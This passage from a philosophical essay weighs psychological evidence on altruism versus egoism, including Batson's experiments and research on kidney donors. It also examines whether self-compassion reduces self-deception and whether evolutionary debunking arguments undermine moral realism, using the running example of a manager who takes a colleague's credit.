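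The evidence is less clear about whether people help others in order to relieve their own sadness. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help so that they will feel better. Batson's team found that empathic people still helped when they expected something else to improve their mood, but Cialdini's team claimed some support for its own view. Batson and Shaw thought Cialdini was probably wrong but admitted that "we may be the ones who are wrong".

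In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues proposed that people help those with whom they feel a sense of "oneness". They measured it by asking participants to choose between pairs of overlapping circles and to say how much they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. If a helper really thought that she and the other person were the same individual, helping would be a kind of self-interest, like saving for her own old age. But Doris and colleagues point out that neither measure shows that people think this. A woman may say "we" about her sister and still know that they are two people. Batson's team also objected to Cialdini's methods, and found in two experiments that empathy did matter.

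These experiments are evidence against several selfish motives but not all of them. Helping in secret doesn't rule out fear of punishment if people think God is watching, and Doris and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested whether empathic people help because they fear divine punishment. People may also help because they follow a rule that one should, without aiming to benefit themselves or anyone else. In that case egoism would be false, but the helpers wouldn't be altruists either.

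The link between empathy and helping has held up well. McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 with 680 people online. They also found that asking people to be objective reduces empathy, while asking them to imagine someone's feelings may do little to increase it, contrary to what Batson supposed. If so, many of Batson's "high empathy" participants may have been responding as they normally would.

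Children also help before they are likely to be managing their reputations. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. There is some evidence that rewarding children for helping makes them less keen to help, which would be odd if they had helped only for rewards. These studies control for selfish motives less well than Batson's, since the children may already have learned that adults like helpful children.

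### A coin that nearly always favours its owner

Batson also found some of the best evidence that people care more about seeming fair than about being fair. In *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), he and his colleagues asked each student to assign one of two tasks to herself and the other to a participant she would not meet. One task offered raffle tickets and the other was dull. They gave each student a coin and told her that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping the coin.

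Half of the 20 students flipped the coin, and nine of those ten then gave themselves the better task. If all ten had obeyed a fair flip, nine or more would have won only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). Some must have ignored the result or flipped again, yet those who used the coin rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't. Later experiments found much the same with the sides of the coin labelled, so people weren't just confused about what heads meant. But when students sat in front of a mirror, only half of those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task.

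These results don't contradict the experiments with Elaine. The other participant in the coin experiment faced a dull quarter of an hour, not electric shocks, and the students had no particular reason to feel sorry for him. People seem to be better at caring about someone whose suffering they can see than at being fair to a stranger. That is a problem for the manager's colleague, because he isn't suffering and she owes him fairness. But the effect of the mirror suggests that the hypocrisy can change, and the students' dishonesty, unlike Trivers's missing chalk, was easy to notice if they paid attention.

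In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson interpret much charity as display. Generosity shows that a person has resources to spare and would make a good friend or ally, so Simler and Hanson expect people to give in ways others can see. They report that only about 1% of donations to public charities are anonymous. They also cite a survey in which people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who mainly wanted to save birds should pay much more to save a hundred times as many.

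The survey about drowning birds is weaker evidence than it seems that people's concern is for display. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that empathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Someone may be sincerely upset by the thought of one drowning bird without being a hundred times more upset by the thought of a hundred. The survey shows that people's concern is a poor guide to where money does the most good, but not that the concern is fake.

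Display may also explain why generosity evolved without being anyone's motive for it. Simler and Hanson suggest that spontaneous compassion is attractive in an ally because it doesn't look calculated, a view close to Robert Frank's. If kind people made better allies, selection could have favoured kindness because it impressed others. Doris and colleagues describe a similar case from Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, in which a person comes to want others' good for its own sake because she has benefited from having that desire. Piccinini and Schulz see a "taint" of egoism in how she got the desire, but they still count it as altruistic.

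### People who give a kidney to a stranger

A few people give a kidney to someone they have never met. This is a hard case for egoists, because the donor has surgery and loses an organ, and may never hear from the person who gets it. Donors don't always win admiration either, since people don't necessarily regard such donations as desirable and occasionally frown on them (Kalenscher, 2017).

The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues study donors through social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people who are less close. They ask participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the closest at number 1 and someone they barely know, or a stranger, at number 100. Participants then make choices such as keeping $115 or taking $75 while the person at number 20 also gets $75. Someone who chooses to share has given up $40. The amount people will give up usually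 follows the formula

v = V/(1 + kN)

where v is the amount, N is the other person's place on the list, V is the amount before any discounting, and k measures how quickly generosity falls with distance.

Georgetown University reported a study in 2017 in which 21 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 39 others made choices like these. Marsh said that the donors would sacrifice as much for the 100th person as the average person would for the 20th. If V is the same for both groups, the donors' k must be a fifth as large. Suppose V is $80 and an ordinary person's k is 0.05. She gives up 80/(1 + 0.05 × 20) = $40 for the 20th person, but only 80/(1 + 0.05 × 100) = $13.33 for the 100th. A donor with a k of 0.01 gives up 80/(1 + 0.01 × 100) = $40 for the 100th person.

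The donors didn't see strangers as any closer to themselves than other people did. This counts against oneness as the explanation, and suggests that the donors cared more than others did about people they recognised as distant.

The group then looked at other kinds of altruist. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 people who had rescued someone at great risk, done dangerous aid work, or donated a kidney, bone marrow or part of their liver. Kidney donors were split by whether they had chosen the recipient. Four of the six altruist groups discounted significantly less than the ordinary adults. For people who gave a kidney to a stranger, the estimated k was about a quarter of the ordinary adults' value, with a 95% confidence interval from about a tenth to two thirds.

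Five groups also scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty and humility, and four reported feeling less distress in emergencies. If extraordinary altruists helped mainly to escape their own distress, we would expect them to feel more of it than other people.

But questionnaires are bad at detecting self-deception, since someone who falsely believes that she is humble will score well. The altruists also answered them after doing their good deeds, which may have changed how they saw themselves. Rhoads and colleagues reply that the altruists didn't score unusually high on empathic concern, though we might expect them to if they were flattering themselves. Law and colleagues have since weakened this reply by finding that 65 organ donors reported more empathic concern than 176 ordinary people. The surgery is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, followed by the choices about money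 and then the questionnaires.

Donors might be as selfish as everyone else but have better self-control. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, tested this by scanning the brains of altruists and ordinary people (77 in all) while they made social discounting choices. They found no sign that the altruists were making an effort to overcome selfishness. The groups differed instead in regions that represent how much an outcome is worth to a person, including the amygdala. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that people with damage to part of the amygdala were less generous overall and that their generosity fell more steeply with social distance, which suggests that the region affects generosity.

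A scan can't show whether a donor values a stranger's health for its own sake or because of how she expects to feel. But it does suggest that people don't always have to overcome selfish impulses to be generous. In the same study, 25 of the ordinary participants trained in a meditation meant to increase kindness. They didn't give more afterward, but they found the choices harder.

Caring so much about strangers may not harm relationships with family and friends. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied 59 kidney donors, 71 other people and the person closest to each of them. In some choices, participants divided money between their closest friend or relative and someone more distant, and one choice, picked at random, was actually paid out. Donors were more willing than the other participants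 to split the money evenly. The donors' friends and relatives didn't report significantly worse relationships, perhaps because these friends and relatives were also unusually generous to distant people. The evidence that the relationships were equally good was moderate on one measure and weak on the other.

People can also become generous for reasons other than sympathy. Law and colleagues also studied 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. They reported giving away an average of 15.6% of their income, compared with 10.5% for the organ donors and 3.7% for the ordinary participants. They were no more empathic than ordinary people but did better on several tests of reasoning. Within the groups, people with more empathy or better reasoning tended to give more impartially. Some effective altruists may be acting more on a moral principle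 than out of sympathy. That counts as altruism if they want to help people, but not if they just want to obey the principle, though neither aim is selfish.

### Could anyone refute hidden selfishness?

According to a story in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abraham Lincoln was once arguing that everyone is selfish when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion pointed out that he had just refuted himself. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

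Lincoln's reply is weaker evidence for egoism than it seems. People often feel good after getting something because they wanted it, and he would hardly have worried about the piglets if he hadn't cared what happened to them. An egoist can answer that he cared about them only as a means to his own peace of mind. But if that were true, he should have been just as happy to get the same peace of mind in an easier way, say by taking a pill that made him forget the piglets.

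Batson's method works in the same way and doesn't require people to know their own motives. Someone who unconsciously wants to avoid guilt should still take an easy excuse not to help. Experiments can therefore provide evidence against particular kinds of unconscious egoism, and they have done so for several of the most plausible ones. They can't refute an egoist who says only that helpers must get some hidden benefit. But unless he says what the benefit is, he can't explain why empathic people stayed to help Elaine when others left.

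Batson and Shaw argue that egoism is simpler because it has one kind of ultimate motive instead of two, but that this no longer favors it once there is good evidence of even one altruistic motive. Psychologists then need both kinds anyway, and have no reason to assume that an unclear case is selfish. The evidence that empathy produces altruistic motives is good enough to make egoism the less likely view, but it isn't proof, because some egoistic explanations, such as fear of God, haven't been tested.

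### Caring about someone and wanting the credit

The manager may well have both kinds of motive. Batson and Shaw treat them as separate motives in one person that can add together when they favor the same act. Suppose her concern for her colleague counts for 6, the praise she expects for naming him counts for 5, and her reasons not to name him count for 4. Either motive would be enough on its own, so she would name him even if nobody noticed. It would be strange to call her act selfish just because she also expects praise.

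If she would lose a promotion worth 8 by naming him, neither motive is enough alone. She names him only because she has both, so her concern and the audience each made a difference. Her act is partly altruistic, and her colleague has less reason to rely on her when nobody is watching.

She may not be able to tell by introspection which case she is in. But she could check whether she credited him the last time he gave her a useful idea in private and she had nothing to gain by doing so.

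## Can people be kind to themselves without fooling themselves?

Suppose the manager checks and finds that she didn't name her colleague last time either. She could tell herself that everyone does this, that she was under pressure and that she should go easy on herself. All of that might be true and still be a comfortable way to avoid apologising. Because self-kindness feels like a virtue, it could make self-deception hard to notice.

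A harsh judgement of oneself isn't accurate just because it hurts. Evolution may have encouraged both excuses and harsh self-criticism. Flattering beliefs help people persuade others, and self-criticism may have kept our ancestors from offending the people they depended on.

### Self-compassion and self-esteem

In *Self-Compassion*, the psychologist Kristin Neff (2022) describes three components of self-compassion, each with an opposite. Self-kindness means caring about one's own distress instead of condemning oneself. Common humanity means seeing failure as part of every human life. Its opposite, isolation, is the feeling that everyone else is doing fine. Mindfulness means noticing a painful thought without avoiding it or getting carried away by it. Someone who gets carried away goes from thinking "I made a mistake" to thinking "I am a mistake".

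Mindfulness rules out denying a fault, but someone who sets out to be self-compassionate can still end up making excuses. The manager can tell herself "everyone does this" to remember that a lapse doesn't make her uniquely bad, or to avoid admitting that it was a lapse.

Self-esteem is a person's evaluation of her own worth, and it often depends on success or on feeling better than others. People who need to feel superior have a reason to inflate their opinions of themselves. Self-compassion doesn't require people to compare themselves with others. Neff and a colleague measured people's feelings of self-worth 12 times over eight months and found that these feelings were more stable in people with more self-compassion. Self-esteem was also clearly associated with narcissism, while self-compassion was not.

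In practice, self-compassion and self-esteem overlap a great deal. In *Self-Esteem and Self-Compassion*, Muris and Otgaar (2023) combined 76 studies with 35,537 participants and found a correlation of about 0.6 between the two. Self-compassion was no better than self-esteem at predicting well-being (0.36 against 0.39) or psychological problems (−0.41 against −0.43). They also describe a four-year study of 2,809 adolescents in which self-esteem predicted later self-compassion but not the reverse. If people can be kind to themselves only when they already think well of themselves, self-compassion may depend on some of the beliefs it was supposed to make unnecessary. But those beliefs needn't be false. The manager can think she is worth caring about without thinking her ideas are better than her colleague's.

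### An old alarm and a new imagination

In *The origins and nature of compassion focused therapy*, the clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert (2014) traces shame and self-attack to the way the human brain evolved. He describes three old emotional systems. The threat system produces anxiety, anger and disgust, and prepares an animal to fight, flee or submit. The drive system makes the animal want things like food, sex and status. The soothing system produces contentment when the animal is safe and has what it needs. In mammals, a parent's care can also activate the soothing system.

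About two million years ago, our ancestors began to develop new abilities to imagine, to anticipate and to think about themselves. These abilities can set off the old systems without any outside event. Imagining a meal can make a hungry person's mouth water, and imagining a critic can alarm her much as a real critic would. Someone who attacks herself is then both the source of the threat and its target. Gilbert calls the result a "tricky brain", but he thinks people can partly remedy it by directing towards themselves the motives that evolved for caring for others.

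The threat system follows a "better safe than sorry" rule, which makes false alarms common. Suppose that missing a real threat of rejection costs 20 and worrying about an unreal one costs 1. If p is the probability that the threat is real, worrying is the better bet when

20p > 1 − p

or when p is more than about 5%. An alarm with this setting would go off at a 10% chance of rejection, and nine in ten of those alarms would be false. Harsh self-criticism could therefore be useful on average and still be a poor guide to what a person has done.

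But a sensitive alarm doesn't require a false belief, just as Pinker argued that motivation doesn't require one. The manager could dread admitting her lapse and still know that her colleagues are unlikely to reject her. Compassion-focused therapists meet clients who know they weren't to blame for being abused but still feel that they were. These clients already have the right belief, so they can learn to calm the feeling without fooling themselves.

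The therapy still carries some risk of self-deception. Therapists help clients find alternatives to their self-critical thoughts, and give less weight to the evidence for an alternative than to whether the client finds it kind and helpful. A client could therefore adopt a thought that is flattering but false. This matters little for a client who blames herself for abuse, since the kinder thought is true, but it would matter for the manager.

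The evolutionary account is plausible, but the three systems simplify how emotion works, and even if the therapy works, that wouldn't show that they evolved as described. People can also learn self-criticism from parents who bullied or neglected them, which is part of the therapy's own account. There is some evidence that self-criticism has social benefits today. In *Presenting a Self-Compassionate Image After an Interpersonal Transgression* (2015), 208 people judged statements by someone who had let them down. Less self-compassionate participants were more likely to forgive an offender who criticised herself. So a person may gain from sincerely exaggerating her guilt as well as her merits. The benefit depends on the listener, since more self-compassionate participants preferred offenders who were kinder to themselves.

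### Is it really "not your fault"?

Compassion focused therapists use this evolutionary history to reduce shame. A client didn't choose an easily alarmed brain, or a childhood that made it worse, so her anxiety and self-attack are not her fault. The therapists believe people who stop blaming themselves for their symptoms are freer to take responsibility for dealing with them.

This is a good inference about things people didn't choose. A driver isn't to blame for her poor eyesight, but she is responsible for wearing her glasses. Similarly, the manager isn't to blame for wanting status, and perhaps not for remembering the idea as hers, but she knew there was an email and could have opened it. If not choosing her brain excused her for leaving the email closed, it would excuse everything anyone has ever done, since nobody chooses their brain.

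The history also can't be the main reason for self-compassion, because people often need self-compassion most when something is their fault. Breines and Chen (2012), in *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation*, point out that we can feel compassion for another person while disapproving of what she did, and that the same applies to ourselves. On this view, the manager can be kind to herself without first finding herself innocent, so she has one less reason to look for excuses.

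Trials of compassion focused therapy can't show whether hearing "it's not your fault" makes people behave less responsibly, because they test the evolutionary explanation together with imagery and other exercises. Answering that question would take experiments that test the message on its own.

### Do self-compassionate people see themselves accurately?

In one of five studies that Leary, Tate and colleagues (2007) reported in *Self-Compassion and Reactions to Unpleasant Self-Relevant Events*, participants watched a video of themselves or of someone else in an awkward situation and rated the performance. People low in self-compassion rated their own performances lower than observers did. Breines and Chen take this research as evidence that self-compassionate people appraise themselves more realistically.

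Observers may be too polite about an embarrassing video, so their ratings aren't a perfect standard, but they are a better guide to what other people will think. According to Bruk, Scholl and Bless, people tend to judge their own displays of vulnerability more harshly than observers do. If the manager keeps quiet about a mistake because she expects everyone to despise her for admitting it, a less harsh expectation may also be more accurate.

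But the video study found that people with little self-compassion underrated themselves, whereas the manager overrates her contribution. Becoming kinder to themselves might help people correct both errors, or it might just make them think better of themselves. The study doesn't show which.

Another of the five studies comes closer to the manager's case. Leary's team asked people to recall an event that had made them feel bad about themselves and guided some of them towards self-compassion. According to a Wake Forest University account of an earlier version of the research, these participants listed ways in which other people have similar experiences, wrote to themselves as they would to a friend, and described the event without emotion. The exercise led people to acknowledge their own part in the event without being overwhelmed by bad feelings. Nobody checked their accounts against what had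 happened, but if the exercise mainly produced excuses, we would expect them to admit less.

Duke Today's *Self-Compassion May be More Important Than Self-Esteem in Dealing With Negative Events* (2007) reports the researchers' own doubts. Self-compassionate people might examine themselves less deeply, and they might become complacent about future mistakes. Four of the five studies also dealt with fairly mild events. Shallower self-examination would be a serious problem here, because von Hippel and Trivers argue that people can deceive themselves just by not looking for the truth.

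### Do they try harder to put things right?

Breines and Chen tested whether self-compassion makes people complacent. In each of four experiments, one group took a self-compassionate view of a weakness, wrongdoing or failure, a second group received a boost to its self-esteem, and a third either wrote about a hobby or did nothing extra. These are the average results:

| | Self-compassion | Self-esteem | Third group |
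|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a weakness can change (0 to 2) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Wish to make amends and not repeat a wrong (1 to 7) | 4.97 | 4.11 | 4.36 |
| Seconds spent studying after a failed test | 307 | 230 | 203 |
| Motivation to change a weakness (1 to 7) | 4.37 | 4.00 | 3.90 |

The experiment in the second row matters most for the manager. In it, 91 students described something they still felt guilty about, such as cheating on a partner or in an exam. Those who then wrote to themselves with kindness and understanding were more motivated to make amends and avoid doing it again. They scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher on this motivation than the self-esteem group.

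Kindness may not have caused all of this difference. The self-compassion group spent the exercise thinking about what they had done wrong, while the other groups wrote about their good qualities or a hobby. Thinking about a wrong for longer might make people more eager to apologise, whether or not they are kind to themselves. A group that wrote about the event critically or neutrally would have been a better comparison. The first experiment partly avoids this problem because its self-esteem group also wrote about their weakness, but it measured only people's beliefs about change.

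The studying experiment measured behaviour. Eighty-six Berkeley students took a hard vocabulary test and averaged 4 out of 10. Before they studied for a second test, one group read that many students find such tests difficult and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves. Another group read that they must be intelligent if they got into Berkeley. The self-compassion group studied longest, but its lead over the self-esteem group was not quite significant (P = 0.085). Its average on the second test was 7.4 out of 10, not significantly higher than the 6.9 and 7.0 of the other two groups. Neff's review reports the extra study time, but not that the lead over the self-esteem group fell short of significance or that the test scores did not differ significantly.

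In the last experiment, participants could choose to meet someone who had overcome a weakness like their own, someone who still had it, or someone who had it worse. Fifteen of the 18 people in the self-compassion group chose the person who had overcome it, compared with 19 of 30 in the self-esteem group and 11 of 25 in the hobby group. Again, the difference from the self-esteem group wasn't significant. Self-compassion seems to have a more reliable advantage over doing nothing or thinking about a hobby than over a boost to self-esteem.

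Self-compassion does not seem to make people excuse their own wrongdoing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Self-compassion decreases acceptance of own immoral behaviors*, measured self-compassion in China and raised it experimentally in the United States, then asked participants to judge their own moral transgressions. In both countries, more self-compassionate people were less accepting of their own bad behaviour.

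Muris and Otgaar go too far in writing that they could find no study of whether self-compassion leads to self-indulgence, since Breines and Chen set out to test whether it makes people excuse their own mistakes. But their experiments lasted minutes and didn't record whether anyone apologised. They also cite research linking self-compassion to a wish to correct mistakes in relationships among women and among conscientious men. So self-compassion may help mainly those who already want to put things right.

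### What training can change

People can learn to be more self-compassionate, at least according to their own reports. Across 22 randomised trials of therapies related to self-compassion, self-compassion improved by 0.52 standard deviations more in the treated groups than in the comparison groups. Anxiety improved by 0.46 standard deviations more, and depression by 0.40. But when researchers counted only the trials in which the comparison group also received an active treatment, none of these differences was statistically significant.

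What the trials show depends heavily on the comparison group. People on a waiting list get no attention from a therapist and have no reason to expect to improve. If a compassion course beats a waiting list but not another treatment, the benefit may come from things that many treatments share, such as a sympathetic listener. The course would still be useful to patients, but the trials wouldn't show that self-compassion has a special effect.

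Results for self-criticism are similar or smaller. *Effectiveness of Emotion‐Focused Therapy for Self‐Criticism* compares several earlier analyses. Wakelin and colleagues found a reduction of 0.51 standard deviations across 20 randomised trials of self-compassion training, and judged the trials to be of moderate quality. *Effect of compassion-focused therapy on self-criticism and self-soothing* (Vidal and Soldevilla, 2023) reports a reduction of 0.30 in feelings of inadequacy, based on only seven controlled trials with 640 people. *The effectiveness of compassion focused therapy with clinical populations* (Millard, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports reductions of 0.28 in feelings of inadequacy and 0.34 in self-hatred in clinical groups.

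*The Effectiveness of Compassion Focused Therapy for the Three Flows of Compassion* (Brown and Ashcroft, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of adult patients and found gains in self-compassion of 0.23 to 4.14 standard deviations. A gain of 4.14 is hard to believe for any talking therapy. The studies averaged only about 21 participants, so a few unusual patients could change a result greatly, and not all the studies were randomised. Reductions in self-criticism ranged from 0.29 to 1.56, but the evidence on internal shame, or seeing oneself as bad, was limited and inconsistent. For young people, *The Use and Outcomes of Compassion‐Focused Group Interventions* describes one trial in which a compassion group raised self-compassion by only 0.10 more than usual treatment, a difference that wasn't significant.

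### Could a self-deceiver score well?

Most of this research relies on the Self-Compassion Scale, a questionnaire that Neff designed. People rate from 1 to 5 how often statements such as "I try to be loving towards myself when I'm feeling emotional pain" apply to them. Someone who has just spent eight weeks learning self-compassion knows which answers are considered good, and someone who mistakes her excuses for self-compassion will give herself a high score.

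Other people's ratings offer a partial check on how self-compassionate people say they are. Neff and colleagues (2007) found that people's scores on a self-compassion questionnaire correlated with their therapists' ratings of them. In *Emotional recovery following divorce*, observers listened to separated people talk about their marriages and rated how self-compassionate they sounded. The observers' ratings agreed to some extent with the speakers' own. At first, higher ratings of both kinds were associated with lower distress, but by the end of the study this was true only of the observers' ratings. The questionnaire therefore measures something real, but it may miss something that listeners can hear.

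A more specific dispute concerns the half of the scale that asks about self-judgement, isolation and over-identification. Neff reverses the scores on these items, so rarely criticising oneself counts as self-compassion. Suppose one person almost never thinks about her faults but isn't especially kind to herself either. She gets 5 on each of the three reversed parts and 2 on each of the others, for an average of 3.5. Someone who faces her faults, criticises herself now and then and responds kindly might get 3 on the reversed parts and 4 on the others. Her average is also 3.5, so a person in denial can get the same score as someone who is honest and kind to herself.

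Muris and Otgaar object to the combined score for a different reason. They think the negative items measure vulnerability rather than compassion, and so exaggerate the link between low self-compassion and psychological problems. Neff answers that warmth and coldness towards oneself lie on one continuum, like temperature. She argues that cold predicts frostbite better than warmth does, but that this is no reason to measure them separately. She also cites an analysis of 20 samples, totalling 11,685 people, in which a single general factor explained 95% of the reliable variation in answers.

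That analysis is good evidence that the answers go together in most people, but it doesn't show why a particular person reports little self-criticism. Researchers studying self-deception would be safer reporting the two halves separately and comparing them with what people do.

### Would she open the email?

Self-compassion could reduce self-deception by making the truth less painful. Suppose the manager hasn't yet opened the email. Let K be how much she values knowing the truth, q the chance that the email shows the idea was her colleague's, P the pain of finding this out, and L what she would then have to give up. She will open it if

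K > q(P + L)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that K is 4, q is 0.3 and P is 20, and that she has nothing to give up. The right-hand side is 6, so she leaves the email closed. If self-compassion halves the pain to 10, the right-hand side falls to 3 and she opens it. But if the truth would also lose her a promotion worth 8, the right-hand side rises to 5.4 and she leaves the email closed again, because self-compassion doesn't reduce the advantage of persuading the board.

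Complacency would lower K. If being kind to herself also made her care less about the truth, so that K fell to 2, she would leave the email closed even with no promotion at stake. The experiments give some reason to think this doesn't usually happen to people who already feel guilty, since Breines and Chen's students became more eager to make amends. Neff also cites an analysis of 136 samples in which self-compassionate people reported much less denial and avoidance, though people in denial are unlikely to report it accurately.

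The evidence therefore makes it plausible that self-compassion weakens one motive for self-deception, the wish to avoid feeling bad about oneself. It also makes "never" in step 4 look wrong, because some people seem to admit a wrong, treat themselves kindly and still want to repair it. But the students already recognised that they had done wrong, whereas the manager sincerely thinks she is fair. Breines and Chen say they didn't test whether self-compassion leads people to seek out bad news about themselves.

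Researchers could test this by asking people to estimate their share of the work on a joint project, randomly assigning some of them to a self-compassion exercise, and then letting everyone decide whether to open a sealed record of who contributed what. If people who did the exercise were more likely than the others to open the record and correct their estimates, self-compassion would have reduced self-deception. If they felt better but left the record sealed, the exercise would have made it more comfortable for them to avoid the truth.

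## Does an evolutionary origin give a reason to distrust moral judgement?

Suppose the manager checks her past behaviour and decides that she owes her colleague the credit. She is relying on the moral belief that people should repay those who help them. Natural selection probably helps explain why she holds this belief, since ancestors who returned favours kept receiving them. If she would have believed it whether or not it was true, she may have to distrust her values as well as her motives.

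This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses its justification because of how people came to hold it. It doesn't show that the belief is false. A stopped clock may show the right time, but someone who learns that it has stopped no longer has a reason to believe it.

### Street's dilemma

The best-known version is the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it after careful thought.

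Street begins with judgements that people make in nearly every culture, for example that we have reason to protect our own lives and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack their young. Street thinks selection shaped our moral opinions indirectly. It favoured simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that it should help another that has groomed it, and these later influenced the opinions of creatures with language. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and human moral codes would probably look very different. Street admits that the details are speculative.

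A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, selection pushed our values without regard to the truth, and we would be very lucky if they turned out to be right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

The realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, just as it favoured those who noticed predators. Street considers this poor science. An animal that notices a fire can avoid burning, but it is unclear how an ancestor would have benefited from perceiving an independent truth that she ought to feed her child. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should feed their children fed them, and therefore had more descendants. That explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. It also helps explain why people tend to favour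 their own group. Many people now think this is wrong, so a realist can hardly say that the tendency evolved because our ancestors recognised that outsiders matter less.

Richard Joyce's version, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), has a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that her belief came from the pill should give it up until she has checked. Joyce thinks evolution has done something similar with morality. Our ancestors cooperated better because they thought of some acts as forbidden, and this would have helped them even if nothing was really forbidden. He concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified unless we can find independent support for them.

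Street's and Joyce's arguments threaten different views of morality. Street thinks we know some moral truths, so she gives up realism. If what is good depends on what people would value after making their values consistent, it is no coincidence that their values are roughly right. Joyce thinks ordinary moral claims are supposed to bind people whatever they value, so giving up realism would not protect those claims from his argument. His argument has less force against the view that moral judgements merely express feelings, because a feeling can't be true or false in the way a belief can.

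If Street is right, the manager can still know that she owes her colleague credit, though that truth depends on human values. If Joyce is right, she should suspend judgement on whether she does. Neither conclusion is a reason to trust an AI's moral judgement over a person's if the AI learned morality from human writing, since it would have learned from the people whose values are in doubt.

### Can reflection correct evolved values?

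People can question the tendencies they inherit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that selection could explain why people make moral judgements without explaining everything they conclude, just as it doesn't explain the content of physics. People may believe in equal human dignity because they thought carefully and understood something true.

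Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she doesn't think it solves the problem, because people can test a moral belief only against other moral beliefs and the facts. If selection distorted the beliefs they started with, it also distorted the ones they use as tests. Physicists are better off, because an experiment can contradict a theory they all find appealing.

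Reflection can correct moral beliefs only if enough of them were roughly right to begin with. Suppose three clocks in a house show 3:00, 3:02 and 5:40. If most of the clocks are roughly right, comparing them will show which one is wrong. But if someone set each of them at random, the comparison is useless, because the two that nearly agree do so by chance. Street's argument doesn't show that too few of our moral beliefs started out roughly right, but the realist needs some reason to think that enough of them did.

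A realist might suggest that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics. Street answers that such insight would have to be highly specialised, and that specialised abilities rarely arise by accident. The human eye, for example, is not a by-product of something unrelated. Her answer is weaker if moral insight uses abilities that people need anyway, such as noticing that two cases are alike. But deciding which similarities matter still takes moral judgement.

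### Could evolved values match the true ones?

Other realists accept that moral truth did not influence selection, but argue that selection led people towards some moral truths anyway. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. The philosopher David Enoch proposes a similarly indirect link between people's values and moral truth. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, because selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, their values will partly match what is good.

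Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pain, for example, really is bad, then selection led us to a true belief by making us think so. If pain isn't bad, he argues, many of our values are badly mistaken, but moral realists already accepted that this was possible. He concludes that evolution gives realists nothing new to worry about.

This seems to assume what it needs to prove. Someone who has taken Joyce's pill can't reassure herself by saying that Napoleon did win at Waterloo and so the pill happened to give her a true belief. The realist's best reply is that we face the same problem with our senses. Although we can check our eyes against our ears, we can't check all our senses without relying on at least one of them.

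In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Katia Vavova develops this reply by distinguishing the complaint that we have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are true from the complaint that we have good reason to think they are mistaken. If the lack of an independent reason were enough to make us give up a belief, we would also have to give up everything we have learned through our senses, including the theory of evolution.

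Evidence of error would be a more serious problem, but Vavova argues that Street can't provide it for morality as a whole. To show that evolved beliefs differ from moral truths, we need some idea of what those truths are. For example, we might say that selection misled people about race, because we believe racial discrimination is wrong. If we have to set aside every moral belief, we can't say this or estimate how often evolved beliefs are wrong. If we can keep some, we may also keep the belief that pain is bad, and then selection looks like a better guide than Street suggests.

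Street could answer that there are countless consistent systems of values, so it would be an amazing coincidence if ours were the right one. But Vavova points out that this worry doesn't depend on evolution. There are also countless consistent sets of beliefs about the physical world, and most of them are false.

Vavova's argument is a good reply to the claim that evolution shows our moral beliefs are probably false. But it doesn't give realists an explanation of how anyone knows moral truths, and it is still reasonable to ask them for one. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, argues that we don't have enough evidence to tell whether our evolutionary history is one that would undermine moral knowledge, and that this uncertainty might itself support scepticism. It seems reasonable to be less sure of realism on these grounds, but much less reasonable to doubt that cruelty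 is wrong.

### Can evolution discredit only some moral beliefs?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to use evolution more selectively in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They start from a problem that troubled the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He found it rational both to pursue one's own good and to treat everyone's good as equally important, but he couldn't show which should take priority when they conflict.

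De Lazari-Radek and Singer think an intuition is reliable if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and it can't plausibly be explained as the result of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth. In their view, partiality to oneself and one's family fails the third condition, because selection would favour it whether or not it was justified. Equal concern for everyone meets that condition, because ancestors who cared as much for strangers' children as for their own would probably have left fewer descendants. They attribute equal concern to reason, which evolved because it was generally useful but also lets people reach conclusions that don't help anyone reproduce.

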